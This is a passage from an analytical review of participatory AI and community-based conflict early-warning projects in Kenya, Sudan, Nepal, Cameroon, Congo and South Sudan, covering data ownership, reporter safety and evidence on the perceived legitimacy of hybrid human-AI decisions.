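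Hawke and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a reliable classifier needs at least 100 examples of what it has to find. When such posts are rare, somebody may have to read 10,000 posts to collect that many. The later Kenyan project fits this estimate well, with 134 polarising posts in a sample of 10,633. However, about half of these went into the test set, leaving fewer than 100 to train the model.

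To save time, the American project used active learning, in which a model selects the posts that people label. A simple word-counting model gives every post a score between 0 (certainly not polarising) and 1 (certainly polarising). The software mostly shows the labeller posts with scores near 0.5, because labelling those will improve the model most. After each label, it retrains the model and updates the scores. When there are enough labels, the team discards the simple model and uses the labels to train a BERT model, which takes more account of context.

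If the model is wrongly confident that "the wonderful ones" is harmless, active learning will rarely select posts containing the phrase for labelling, so the mistake may go uncorrected. Hawke and colleagues reduce this risk by occasionally including posts the model is confident about. A labeller who already knows the phrase could also search for it and add examples. The team would still need a random set of labelled posts for a fair test, because posts chosen for being difficult don't represent all posts.

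Hawke and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and give no scores for the classifiers or figures for the time saved. Two of the four authors, both peacebuilders and one also a local faith leader, wrote the guidelines and labelled the posts. The other two were the data scientists. Because nobody else took part, the team calls the experiment "collaborative but not participatory". The method is meant to make participation less demanding for busy outsiders, but the experiment did not include any.

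### Relief items in Nepal and rumours in Cameroon

Two humanitarian prototypes involved more people, but neither dealt with conflict. Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response* (2022) describes how the foundation built them with the Red Cross in Nepal and Cameroon.

The Nepalese tool predicts which relief items, such as blankets, buckets or soap, a household will consider essential after a flood. The Red Cross chose this problem because people had complained that the standard packages didn't meet their needs. Volunteers surveyed more than 3,000 households in two districts, and the developers trained the models on the answers. Red Cross staff, officials and residents met in district workshops of about 30 people. The officials invited to the project included police and army representatives. Including them may be acceptable when the subject is relief items, but herders might say very little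 in front of a police officer at a workshop about violence.

Participants objected to using ethnicity as an input, so the developers removed it, and accuracy stayed about the same. Removing it does not guarantee that the model treats ethnic groups equally. A bias audit found that the model was worse at predicting the clothing preferences of two groups. Developers need to know the ethnicity of people in the test data to run such an audit, even if the model never uses it. A conflict forecasting team would face the same choice with records of farmers and herders.

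On held-out data the tool had F1 scores of 0.91 for hygiene items and 0.86 for shelter items, but it was poor at recognising items that people did not need. A tool can have a high F1 score despite this weakness. If households called 80 percent of items essential, a tool that always answered "essential" would score 0.89. Red Cross staff in Mustang, a mountain district, said they would use the tool only if the developers retrained it on data from their own district.

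The prototype in Cameroon let Red Cross volunteers report COVID-19 rumours by text message and receive a suggested reply. Five staff members checked 530 comments already labelled by type of rumour, with at least three people reading each. The team discarded a comment if two or more readers thought its label was wrong, which left 400 for training.

The team then gave a simpler version of the task to 11 volunteers, who worked remotely on their phones after a short briefing. The researchers checked 50 of the results and found 40 were wrong. Nesta suggests that the volunteers may have been bored, struggled with the technology or misunderstood the purpose. Involving local people therefore doesn't guarantee good data, and a project that uses their labels without checking them may end up with a worse model. Build Up's discussions and repeated rounds took more time, but they would probably have revealed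 so many errors early.

Staff also invented new rumours to test the classifier. Its F1 score was 0.75 on these rumours, down from 0.86 on the original test data, partly because realistic rumours often belonged to more than one category and the classifier was poor at assigning several labels. The developers had not found this problem with their own data. They left it for a later version, and Elrha's *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders* now lists the project as closed after 16 months.

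A good part of that time went to delays. Contract negotiations were long, and getting access to existing data took many months. The partners also needed time to stop treating the local Red Cross as an organisation that carries out other people's plans. The objection about time applies less to a second project in the same place, which should be quicker because the partners, data and definitions already exist. An office can also begin by involving residents in the few decisions they care about most, instead of in every step.

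### Consultation and shared decisions

Nesta distinguishes four levels of participation: consultation, contribution, collaboration and co-creation. It places its own two projects at the third level, collaboration. McElhinney and colleagues distinguish more sharply between consultation, in which an organisation asks for views and then decides, and co-design, in which communities hold real authority over the decision. They call consultation without such authority "participation washing" and treat it as a failure of governance.

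The table shows who made some of the main decisions in the projects.

| Decision | Kenya and Sudan | United States | Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an AI tool | Settled before practitioners joined | Settled by the authors | Settled by the project's aims |
| Choose the problem | Practitioners with Build Up | The authors | Red Cross with Nesta |
| Define categories or inputs | Practitioners with Build Up | Two peacebuilders among the authors | Data scientists, with advice from workshops |
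| Provide labels or data | Practitioners | The same two peacebuilders | Surveyed households |
| Train the model | Data scientists | Data scientists | Data scientists |

Participants had the most influence in the middle of the process. All of these projects set out to build an AI tool, so participants could shape the tool but had little chance to choose an alternative. McElhinney and colleagues want participation to begin before anyone has proposed AI, so that a community can say it needs something else. In Karvane, for example, residents might prefer a second crossing or a paid mediator to a program that reads their posts.

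Participation matters in the later steps too. Practitioners in Kenya and Sudan had little contact with the data scientists during training, and several remained unsure how the model used their labels. Most wanted to learn more about it. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that workshops and local data collection are insufficient if outsiders still choose the model, handle procurement and decide how much risk is tolerable. In a warning system, that last decision is largely the choice of alert threshold. Residents can say, without understanding the algorithm, whether they would prefer ten false alarms a year or one missed attack.

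McElhinney and colleagues set conditions for sharing decisions properly. The organisation must:

- record each decision and the reasons for it;
- give communities the information they need about the system's design, performance and limits;
- state which decisions it shares, on what basis, and which it keeps for itself;
- provide a way to complain if it breaks its promises;
- let communities trigger a review that can pause or stop the system.

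An organisation could meet all of these and still have a poor classifier. CDAC's earlier how-to note, *Co-designing AI solutions with crisis-affected communities*, says it is not meant to support the technical co-design of models. Build Up's method covers much of what the guidance leaves out, such as how to label posts and resolve disputes, so a project would need both.

For systems that directly affect people's protection or access to information, McElhinney and colleagues say that an organisation should not deploy the system until communities have real influence over it. This is a demanding rule in a war zone, where participants may face surveillance or reprisals. The guidance recommends anonymous channels, trusted intermediaries and a risk assessment before anyone takes part. These precautions will sometimes take months, and in that case applying the rule strictly would have kept air raid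 warnings such as Sentry's from residents who wanted them immediately. The guidance also describes how to add co-design to a system already in use. For urgent warnings, deploying first seems better, provided that the organisation sets a date for the co-design.

### Cosmetic participation

*Power to the People?*, a 2022 paper on participatory AI, cites a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" and ends with "they profit". The paper uses the poster to warn against participation that leaves the balance of power unchanged. Bondre describes three ways this happens in AI. A company may relabel badly paid data work as community engagement, a project may recruit whoever is easiest to reach, or an organisation may hold workshops to win approval for a decision it has already made.

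The first charge is only partly fair to Build Up. Labelling posts was most of what its participants did, but the Kenyan and Sudanese practitioners also helped decide what the categories were. Cheboi and colleagues anticipate the charge by distinguishing a "data laborer", who applies somebody else's categories, from a co-researcher, who helps choose them. McElhinney and colleagues also count unpaid community labour as participation washing, and Cheboi and colleagues do not say whether their participants were paid.

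Some evidence suggests that weak participation is common. *Exploring the perspectives and practices of humanitarian actors*, a study of digital health projects, found modest progress on participation but only limited influence for people affected by crises. Nesta's review of AI tools for humanitarian action, summarised in *Putting the power of AI into local hands*, found that even among models trained on local data or insights, fewer than a third were intended for use by local organisations or affected people. In December 2024, the CDAC Network and FilmAid Kenya ran a pilot with refugees in Kakuma, in northern Kenya. The network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls it the first documented effort to involve refugees in designing and governing AI, and reports critical gaps between theory and practice.

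The alternative to imperfect participation may be no participation at all. Julie Hawke points out in an essay for the Kroc Institute (2026) that developers can now build a hate speech classifier from machine-written examples, apply rules no community has seen and have language models check the result. Such a tool would be quick and cheap to build, and it might score well. But if the developers and the language models all missed the new meaning of "the wonderful ones", nothing in the procedure would reveal the error.

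A practical way to check whether participation is more than cosmetic is to look for decisions it changed. In Nepal, the developers dropped ethnicity from the model. In Sudan, practitioners chose the target and explained coded terms. Staff in Cameroon found a flaw, but the project ended before anyone fixed it. An office could publish a list of participants' requests, what the developers did about each one, and why they refused any. If the only changes listed are to colours and button labels, the residents of Karvane will have good reason to stop coming to the workshops.

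## Who reports, who responds and who controls the data

A co-designed tool still needs people to run it. Somebody has to notice trouble, check whether reports are true, calm the people involved and tell whoever reported the trouble what happened. Residents can do much of this work. They may also get a say in who sees the information, but a project can use their reports for years without giving them any say in this.

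### From a rumour to a reply

In the Tana Delta in eastern Kenya, massacres between Orma herders and Pokomo farmers killed an estimated 170 people between August 2012 and January 2013. False rumours had increased fear on both sides, and the area had no local radio station or newspaper to correct them. The Sentinel Project (2015), a Canadian organisation, set up a phone service called Una Hakika (Swahili for "Are you sure?") and counted 369 investigations and community interventions during the two-year pilot.

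*Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015), written by the people who ran the service, describes how it handled reports. A resident who hears, for example, that the next village is collecting weapons can text, call or tell one of 200 trained volunteers. A moderator enters the rumour in a database, links it to any earlier reports, and judges how urgent it is, partly by whether it could lead to violence. Staff then ask people who might know, such as the police about a shooting or a local organisation about a remote settlement. They send what they learn back to the place the rumour came from, usually through the same channel. If the rumour is especially dangerous, they may also ask a religious or community leader to speak to people.

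True rumours are harder to answer than false ones. If herders have killed a farmer, confirming it may set off a revenge attack. Staff sometimes delayed such a reply briefly to let tempers cool and consult local leaders. They also added context, such as that the fight had been a personal quarrel, and sent sensitive replies only to the village that had asked. For example, if people in village A report an attack on village B that never happened, the service corrects the story in village A but sends nothing to village C, where people may not have heard the rumour and might remember only the word "attack".

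This restriction was weaker than it sounds because the project also let all participating communities and outside researchers see its rumour database. Anybody in village C with internet access could have used it to read about the attack.

In August 2015, someone in the village of Nduru reported fears about a missing fisherman to Una Hakika. Over the next four days, people in nine other villages reported the same story. By the fifth day the fisherman's body had been found, and officials used Una Hakika to explain what had happened and appeal for calm. Staff heard the story from Kipao a day later than from Ngao, which is very close by, probably because the two villages are enemies and seldom exchange news.

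### What the surveys in the delta measured

The team surveyed residents of 12 villages in early 2014 and again in September 2015. In the second survey, people said that news from neighbouring villages and the rest of the county reached them three to four days sooner, and slightly more had tried to check a doubtful story. In the first survey, women reported knowing nothing about events around them 16.6 percent more often than men. This gap shrank to 5.4 percent in the second.

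These questions were about information, so the answers do not show whether violence fell. Boyd and colleagues warn against treating the changes as effects of the service. The government had sent a large security force to the delta, other organisations were working there, and more time had passed since the massacres. The team had no comparison group of villages without the service.

Some violence continued, including reprisal attacks and murders around Hurara in the late summer of 2015. The team points out that its staff had identified this area as high-risk in November 2014. But the project's timeline records a clash between farmers and herders there in July 2014, so the staff had recognised a conflict that was already under way.

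The Sentinel Project later took the model to the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan. Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *The Sentinel Project Case Study 1* (2025) reports over 27,000 subscribers there between 2020 and 2022, more than five times the target. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the replies prevented any attacks.

### Observers and peace committees in South Sudan

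Residents who report a threat also need somebody willing to act on it. Smith's *Strengthening Early Warning Systems Through Community Evidence* describes a project by the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground in Bentiu, Bor and Juba. Displaced people there lived in protected sites inside UN bases, where they still faced gang violence, sexual violence and fights over aid. They knew where to complain but did not trust the authorities to handle complaints properly.

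Search for Common Ground trained "embedded observers" and gave each one a smartphone and a form to return every week. Staff combined the forms into a monthly analysis for officials and international organisations. The observers also met regularly with peace committees and community leaders, so they could get a local response without waiting for the monthly analysis. In Bor, the mayor and the commissioner joined these meetings and brought in by-laws to control gang violence. In Bentiu, the discussions led to measures against early and forced marriage.

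According to Smith, the share of people who felt safe walking alone rose from 60 to 92 percent, and the share who felt able to prevent atrocities rose from 70 to 91 percent. She gives no sample size and no comparison with sites without observers. Even with only 50 people in each survey, a rise from 60 to 92 percent would be too large to attribute to chance, so bias is the more serious concern. The observers collected the data on their own project, and residents may have given the answers they thought the observers wanted. Something else may also have made the sites safer.

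Counting responses is a more direct test. UNDP's *From Community Peace Infrastructure to Trusted Mediators* (2026) describes another South Sudanese network, in which ten peace committees work alongside an app that sends alerts to a situation room in Juba. In the year to November 2025, 38 of the 79 alerts sent through the app got a timely response, and the committees responded to 50 of the 129 cases reported to them. In total, 88 of the 208 alerts and cases got a response, or 42 percent. UNDP announces an "89% increase in timely responses", compared with 38 percent the year before, but its counts don't support this. If the two years are comparable, the response rate rose by about four percentage points.

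More than half of the warnings therefore got no timely response, even though each committee had a $1,500 seed grant and money for phone calls and transport. According to the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *Early warning in South Sudan*, warnings fail there because they do not always reach the right authorities and because armed forces preoccupied with the war give low priority to protecting civilians.

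In Nasarawa, Nigeria, residents told the police they recognised the signs of a coming attack and asked for officers. Smith reports that the police ignored them and the attack went ahead. She warns that people whose warnings are dismissed will look for other ways to defend themselves, which could mean buying guns.

### The Lake Turkana dashboard

Around Lake Turkana in north-western Kenya, local people supply the Water, Peace and Security partnership with information about water and discuss the results with the communities they compete with.

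The lake is salty, so most people depend on groundwater and a few rivers. *Supporting Water Security and Conflict Prevention through Digital Tools* (Patil, Jonoski and Popescu, 2026) describes two models built alongside the partnership's dashboard of conflicts and water points. One shows how rivers feed the lake and how its shoreline moves. The other simulates how herders, fishers and farmers respond to changes in water and climate, and shows where conflicts between them might arise. For example, if a well dries up, simulated herders might move to the next one and crowd out the people already using it. Local data matter here because satellites can show that a pasture has turned brown but not that a nearby pump has broken.

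Water, Peace and Security has also mapped herders' routes, and it uses the dashboard in discussions with the people concerned. Its page *Kenya* describes talks between communities in conflict over water and training in settling disputes. The local partner is an organisation of Turkana pastoralists. Water, Peace and Security says on the same page that early warning systems help to reduce violent incidents, but it gives no count of incidents in Turkana before and after the dashboard. The project has shown that local and remote data can be combined, but it has not yet shown that combining them prevents violence.

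A Kenyan county also cannot organise a response on both sides of the border with Ethiopia. In January 2026, peace workers feared new fighting between the Turkana and the Dassanech, many of whom live in Ethiopia. The Standard's *Drought fuels tensions at Kenya-Ethiopia border* reports that drought was pushing herders into contested pasture near Todonyang. International Alert's *Converging crises fragmented responses* (2026) argues that the region has enough policies and institutions, including the regional warning mechanism CEWARN, but that they have little practical effect because governance is split between sectors, countries, and formal and informal authorities. International Alert is a partner in the Turkana project, so it is being frank about how much a better dashboard can achieve.

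### When participants are parties to the conflict

Peters, McCaul and Cáceres (2023), in *Warnings in Violence and Conflict*, point out that designing warnings in violent places means working with people who may be fighting each other or may benefit from the status quo. Their example is Tegucigalpa in Honduras, where the aid organisation GOAL has developed flood and landslide warnings with residents of gang-controlled neighbourhoods since 2010. They recommend reaching an early agreement about who holds which powers and how to settle disputes.

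Conflict warnings are harder than flood warnings. A flood threatens gang members and their neighbours, so both have reason to want the alarm to work. A cattle raid in Karvane would threaten one side and enrich the other, and someone planning it might sit on the peace committee.

Reprisals are the most serious danger. According to Smith, asking the authorities for help on the Kenyan coast before the 2022 elections could lead to arrest. Search for Common Ground trained young mediators there so that people could report problems to someone other than the authorities. The mediators handled the problems they could and referred larger ones to national commissions.

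The best evidence on the safety of reporters comes from Voix des Kivus ("Voice of the Kivus"), a pilot that began in eastern Congo in 2009. Van der Windt and Humphreys, who describe the pilot in *Crowdseeding Conflict Data* (2014), gave phones to 54 people in 18 villages, and these reporters texted in codes for attacks, displacement and other events. No reporter mentioned a security concern about taking part. This is encouraging, but eleven of the villages joined less than four months before regular operation ended in January 2011. A reporter under threat might also have been afraid to say so by phone.

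Participants with a stake in the outcome can send false reports. In June 2014, Una Hakika received a report from the Pokomo village of Ngao that trucks had carried weapons to the rival Orma village of Kipao. The only evidence was tyre tracks in an area where vehicles often drive. Boyd and colleagues believe that people make such reports to get the police to act against their rivals. Other reports seem meant to get protection. In March 2015, after people reported strangers planting bombs near Ngao, the police set up a camp nearby, and Kipao's residents then complained that the government was siding with Ngao. The team advises staff to investigate even suspicious reports, because some may be true.

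Requiring a second report before acting would stop some lies but also exclude many true reports. Voix des Kivus received 5,491 reports of 4,623 distinct events, so at most 868 events had more than one report and at least 81 percent had only one, even though each village had three reporters. The events included illnesses and social occasions, and reporters may have skipped some because they expected another reporter to cover them. Still, an office that waited for a second report would often never receive one. Phoning somebody on the other side of the dispute would be a better check.

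Local elites can also take over a network, for example when a chief picks the monitors and can influence what they report. Voix des Kivus tried to limit this by having three reporters in each village: the chief, the head of the women's association (or people they appointed), and someone the community elected. Una Hakika had less control over whom it surveyed. In some villages, the interviewers could speak only to volunteers from a meeting called by chiefs and elders, so the surveys probably missed people who avoid the chief.

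A network can exclude people unintentionally. A text service leaves out those who cannot read, so Una Hakika added voice calls and volunteers. UNDP's committees have 185 women and 155 men, although the count does not show whose opinion prevails. Displaced people drop out of a network organised by village unless they can take the phone with them, as the reporters in Congo can. In Karvane, the herders come only in the dry season, so a committee elected in the wet season might have no herders on it.

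### Powers over reports and alerts

From August 2010, reporters in Voix des Kivus could add a number to each message to control who saw it. Of the 1,449 messages with a number, 1,076 were for everyone and 106 were for the project, its close partners and the UN peacekeeping mission. Another 92 were for the project and its close partners only, and 175 were for the project alone. Reporters restricted about a quarter of the messages they numbered, including 267 kept from the peacekeepers.

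But 55 percent of all event messages had no number. Reporters explained that they preferred to let the project decide who should receive them. The default therefore matters more than the choices offered, and the safe default is to share a message with as few people as possible. Voix des Kivus published a bulletin without village names and sent a fuller one to a small group of approved organisations.

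Residents of Karvane could hold similar powers, but a party to the conflict could abuse each of them.

| Power | Good use | Possible abuse | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a report | The teacher tells only the peace committee about the rally | A monitor hides a planned raid | Recruit monitors on both banks |
| Correct an alert | Residents show that three recorded clashes were one brawl | The attackers' friends dispute a true alert | Mark the alert as disputed, keep the original and tell every recipient |
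| Limit recipients | Herders keep their routes from the interior ministry | One side keeps a warning from its intended victims | Always warn the people in danger |
| Stop the system | Residents shut it down after a leak | Attackers switch it off before a raid | Let either bank pause sharing with outsiders, but require both to end local warnings |

A community can also refuse a system at the start. Voix des Kivus began work in a village only after at least 40 percent of residents had come to a meeting, heard about the project and agreed to it. One village started late because too few people came.

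Reporters can always stop sending messages, but this doesn't affect the records a project already holds. To have a real power to stop, they would also need to be able to decide whether those records are deleted.

### Who should own conflict data

Most of the organisations that store and analyse data on African conflicts are outside Africa. Coyle and Bodian (2026), in *Beyond Replication*, argue that Africans should control these data, and they divide control into four parts:

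- deciding what to collect and how to categorise it;
- setting the rules for access, storage and reuse;
- having the equipment to keep and process the data locally or regionally;
- gaining political, strategic or economic value from them.

Coyle and Bodian's argument is partly practical. Systems built on sparse local data often produce only national forecasts, which are of little use to a district, and foreign-funded warning dashboards have often gone offline when the grant ended. Messages to Voix des Kivus similarly dwindled to nothing by July 2011, after the project stopped giving reporters weekly phone credit and feedback that January. Coyle and Bodian also see data as a source of bargaining power, because a local organisation can set conditions for a funder or a software company only if it owns its records rather than merely collecting them for somebody else.

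"African ownership" could mean that a village, a group of local organisations, a government or the African Union owns the data. Coyle and Bodian write of control by a country or a community, but in a conflict these may be opponents. Una Hakika kept its database on a server in the United States to make unauthorised access harder for people in Kenya. On Coyle and Bodian's account, this is dependence on foreign infrastructure, but it probably reassured residents who had reported a policeman. The Taliban's access to the former Afghan government's databases shows how dangerous state-held records can become when a new regime takes power.

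International control does not guarantee that data are safe either. Human Rights Watch (2023) announced in November that the partners in the Kivu Security Tracker, which maps violence in eastern Congo, had learned of a security vulnerability in its database. They took the website offline, informed their researchers and paused data collection. The partners included a research group at New York University, an American foundation and a Congolese institute. Human Rights Watch did not say whether anyone had exploited the vulnerability.

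Coyle and Bodian propose that coalitions of local peacebuilding organisations and technologists agree on standards, access and reuse before anyone collects data. In HumAngle's *AI Cannot Protect What It Does Not Understand*, the media analyst Kofoworola Odozi similarly wants newsrooms and civil society organisations to build a digital library they "completely own and control". HumAngle, a Nigerian news outlet, is proposing its own AI lab, so it has a stake in the idea. Either arrangement would let African organisations, rather than a government ministry, make decisions about the data.

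A coalition could also keep control of data stored elsewhere, for instance by renting a server abroad and holding the encryption keys itself. Coyle and Bodian would probably object that legal rights are weak without local equipment to fall back on, and a foreign company can indeed raise its prices or close the account. For people who might face reprisals, though, that seems a smaller risk than the local security service seizing a server. Whoever owns the database, leaving out unnecessary names is the surest way to protect people.

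### The case for low-technology systems

In his brief for NUPI, Andreas Hirblinger writes that simple methods may remain the better choice for participatory responses in poor areas, at least in the near future. He is concerned that technically demanding systems shut local people out of the analysis, and he notes that the detailed local data AI needs often do not exist. But he suggests that AI chatbots in messaging apps could deliver information suited to each user and place.

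The field projects partly support him. Voix des Kivus ran on basic phones, a cheap laptop, free software and a $25 solar charger for each village. Giving 54 reporters $1.50 each in weekly credit came to $81 a week, not counting staff or the cost of messages. Nineteen of the reporters had only a primary education but still sent usable reports. In the Tana Delta in 2015, 84.6 percent of people surveyed owned a mobile phone but only 36.3 percent used the internet, so a web-based service would have reached fewer than half as many people as a phone line. Internet use has probably grown since then.

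None of these projects compared a simple system with an advanced one, so they show that simple systems can work but not that they work better. Simple systems can also be unsafe, because phone companies can usually read ordinary text messages and a government may be able to force them to hand the messages over. Simple systems take a lot of labour too. Staff of Voix des Kivus translated over a thousand free-text messages by hand. A language model could now speed up this work, but HumAngle warns that such models often miss local expressions in languages such as Hausa and Kanuri.

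A sensible arrangement for Karvane would put the advanced tools in the office and let residents use the phones they already have. Software could sort and translate incoming messages, and the analyst could call the teacher about anything urgent. If the office lost its funding, the teacher and the peace committee could still call each other.

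## What has been measured about legitimacy

People in Karvane might see such an arrangement as an intrusion even if it works well. Advocates of hybrid systems often expect human involvement to solve this problem. In his essay for the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala calls the gap between a model's predictive power and institutional trust a "governance crisis". In *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, Wählisch and Kufus (2025) argue that pairing AI with human facilitators fosters trust and legitimacy in online peace dialogues. Marwala reasons from principle, while Wählisch and Kufus draw on earlier research and their own experience as practitioners. Both works argue for what should earn trust, so a different kind of study is needed to find out what actually earns it.

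Researchers have measured perceived legitimacy repeatedly for government decisions in peaceful countries, but hardly at all for conflict early warning.

### Human, hybrid and automated decisions

The experiment closest to the question is Starke and Lünich (2020), *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*. Starke and Lünich asked 572 people in Germany about three ways of making EU policy: politicians decide alone, an AI system decides alone, or the two decide together. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis to fit the answers. They measured input legitimacy (whether citizens have a democratic say), throughput legitimacy (whether the process is fair and understandable) and output legitimacy (whether the results are good).

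Respondents thought the existing arrangement, with politicians in charge, was the most democratic on input. They rated the hybrid no differently from politicians alone on throughput and output, and tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

The hybrid did better than full automation but no better than people, and it did worse than people on input legitimacy. An office that now sends unchecked alerts might therefore gain some acceptance by adding a reviewer, but one whose analysts write every warning has no reason to expect a model to make its warnings more legitimate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that legitimacy increased in this experiment when AI supported human decision-makers instead of replacing them. That is true compared with AI alone, but a reader could easily take it to mean that hybrids are more legitimate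 than people.

The finding of no difference also doesn't rule out a small gain or loss from adding AI. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 190 people. An experiment that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations, and could easily miss a smaller one.

How researchers describe the AI can matter as much as who decides. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) compared purely human management of government tasks with several descriptions of AI doing them. When the description stressed the practical benefits of AI in routine work, people trusted the government more than they did under human management, but felt less in control. Three other descriptions highlighted the problems of delegating tasks to AI, and all three lowered trust below the level for human management. A warning office that surveys trust in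 its system could therefore raise or lower the result by choosing how to describe the AI beforehand.

*Ties of Trust* (2025) tested a tool that uses a language model to analyse political speeches. Participants rated its analysis as more accurate when they learned that people helped check it. But one group's ratings did not rise when its members heard that the checkers were data journalists, probably because they doubted that anyone judges politics objectively. Access to the original text may also have raised ratings. The average accuracy rating fell from 3.9 to 3.76 and then to 3.17 on charts that did not let participants open the speech, but these were different charts, so the missing text may not fully explain the drop.

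*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a finding that human oversight alone may not make a system seem fairer. It argues that transparency is also not enough unless people have a real way to challenge a result. Knowing that an analyst checks the alerts would probably not satisfy a herder in Karvane who can't get the triple-counted brawl corrected.

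### From survey respondents to Karvane

These results transfer poorly to people living with conflict. The biggest difference is probably which humans the AI is compared with. Respondents in Germany compared AI with politicians whom voters can remove. In Karvane, the human might be an analyst in a foreign capital or a ministry official with relatives on the farmers' bank of the river. Herders who distrust the ministry could reasonably prefer software that involves no officials.

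*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a study in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust. Privacy concerns and existing trust in government or in AI predicted people's answers better. If the same holds in Karvane, human review could raise trust among farmers by 15 percentage points and lower it among herders by as much. In a survey with equal numbers of farmers and herders, these changes would cancel out and the average would show no effect.

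Survey respondents also have little at stake. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) moved the comparison of human and hybrid decisions to energy policy, which is closer to an emergency than ordinary EU business. But a household in an energy crisis doesn't normally have to decide whether to flee during the night, and it doesn't have a neighbour who would gain from the wrong decision.

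Respondents usually judge a system right after reading a description of it, whereas residents live with it for years and learn of its false alarms and missed warnings. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), which compared four ways of reaching a group decision using interviews, votes or both, suggests that outcomes can affect opinions. One participant said of a proposal, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Research on early warning should therefore ask people who lost something because of an alert, such as herders whose animals went thirsty because they stayed away from the river.

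In the same study, participants in one condition drew most of their confidence from seeing how others had voted. In the condition that left people feeling most excluded, one participant wanted to know how the AI had been programmed, and another complained of being given no reasons. These are interview remarks, so they are useful for choosing what to ask in Karvane, but not for estimating how many people there would say the same.

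The samples also differ. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, which found that 47 percent of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35 percent of manufacturing and service workers. An online survey would also miss most people in places like the Tana Delta, where only about a third of people used the internet in 2015.

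Finally, the EU experiment was about policy decisions, while an alert only provides information. The closest equivalent in Karvane to those decisions is the ministry's choice to send police. People might accept automated warnings of danger but object strongly to a machine sending soldiers, so a survey would need to ask about the two separately.

### What co-design projects asked

Cheboi and colleagues' work is closer to conflict early warning. They report that co-design increased practitioners' "ownership" of the hate speech and polarisation classifiers for Sudan and Kenya. They base this on interviews with all six Kenyan practitioners and four of the five Sudanese, before the labelling began and again at the end. The interviews covered what the practitioners knew about building a model, how they felt about AI in peacebuilding, what would make them adopt it and how likely they were to use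 it.

All six Kenyans gave the highest possible answer on likely use before they had labelled any posts, so their scores could not rise. The only individual change reported as a number is one Sudanese participant's drop from five to three. The participant's score fell because the training data for Arabic in conflict settings was poor and the participant had become more convinced that such models need rigorous human oversight.

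The evidence for ownership is therefore what participants said afterwards. One said, "We localized it", and another said of the labelling, "I love it". Some described regaining authority over how data represent their communities. Others had become more worried because they now understood how a government could use the same tools for surveillance.

These comments are believable accounts of ten people's experience. They can't show that co-design caused that experience, because the project had no comparison group of practitioners who received a finished classifier. Participants might have become just as attached to somebody else's tool after a good training course. They joined partly to develop their skills, and that opportunity probably attracted people who already wanted AI to be useful. The people who built the classifiers also wrote the study.

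The project did not ask the Kenyans and Sudanese whose posts the classifiers sort whether they knew about the tool or accepted it. Even a large rise in ownership among practitioners would therefore be little evidence of legitimacy among residents.

Nesta considers that its project to build prototypes for the Red Cross in Nepal and Cameroon "validated" that participatory AI and tools built on local data can help increase trust in AI, but it says more research is needed to establish which factors were responsible. The increase might have come from the participation, the local data, or a year of contact with helpful data scientists. Nesta's summary of the findings does not quantify the increase.

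The field projects that involve residents asked many more people, but about other things.

| Project | Who answered | What they answered about | When | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for Kenya and Sudan | 10 of 11 practitioners | Attitudes to AI and likely use | Before and after | None |
| Una Hakika, Kenya | Residents of 12 villages | Access to news, checking of doubtful stories | Before and after | None |
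| Embedded observers, South Sudan | Residents of protected sites | Feeling safe, feeling able to prevent atrocities | Before and after | None |
| Sentry, Syria | 3,033 people in the area | Whether they acted on warnings | Once, during use | None |

None of these results shows whether people thought anyone had the right to run the system. Voix des Kivus in eastern Congo probably came closest, because it asked each village to agree before work began. That agreement is stronger evidence than a survey answer in one respect, since a village could refuse the project. But the project also brought phones and weekly credit, which may have influenced the decision, and agreement at the start doesn't show what people thought two years later.

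### The 35 percent figure

A search found only one article that gives a number linking co-design to legitimacy in conflict early warning. Osiriehegbe (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Peace*, proposes adding AI to Nigeria's national early warning system while keeping human judgement and community knowledge. In the discussion, Osiriehegbe writes that participatory design is "boosting legitimacy 35% in pilots".

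The article does not identify the pilots, the people who answered or the question they were asked. It is also unclear whether legitimacy rose by 35 percentage points or by 35 percent of its earlier level, for example from 40 to 54 percent.

Osiriehegbe gives the figure twice, with different footnotes. The first footnote cites a report by UN Global Pulse, a data innovation office of the United Nations. The second time, Osiriehegbe credits "Romano's co-design metrics", but the footnote cites a commentary on AI by Jean Yves Ndzana Ndzana. It appeared in the *Conflict and Resilience Monitor* (2025), published by ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, which describes the Monitor's contents as "blog-size commentary". Such a piece might quote a measurement, but it is unlikely to be where the measurement was first published.

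The last possible source for the 35 percent gain is a 2024 article by Lina Romano and others on the participatory design of AI tools for conflict settings, which Osiriehegbe's bibliography lists in the *PeaceTech Journal*. Two searches found neither the article nor a journal of that name, though the article may exist where search engines do not reach. Unless it is found, the figure has no traceable original source and is too poorly supported to repeat as a finding. No other figure for such a gain has been found.

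### Checking the other percentages

The same article contains dozens of other percentages, several of which favour hybrid systems. Osiriehegbe collected no primary data, but chose more than 40 documents through keyword searches and sorted their themes by hand. This method can identify what authors worry about. A figure such as AI's "50% average enhancement potential" would require averaging comparable measurements from those documents, and the article includes no such calculation.

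Osiriehegbe's table credits Ianese's *Artificial Intelligence as a peacebuilding tool* with finding an "80% engagement boost" from using sentiment analysis in public polling. *Artificial Intelligence as a peacebuilding tool* contains no such figure and no experiment that could have produced it. It analyses 158 documents on AI and peace from the Scopus database, published between 1985 and 2024, by counting things like publication years, countries and keywords. Its second half compares AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China. Ianese concludes that the literature gives hardly any indication of what AI does to advance world peace.

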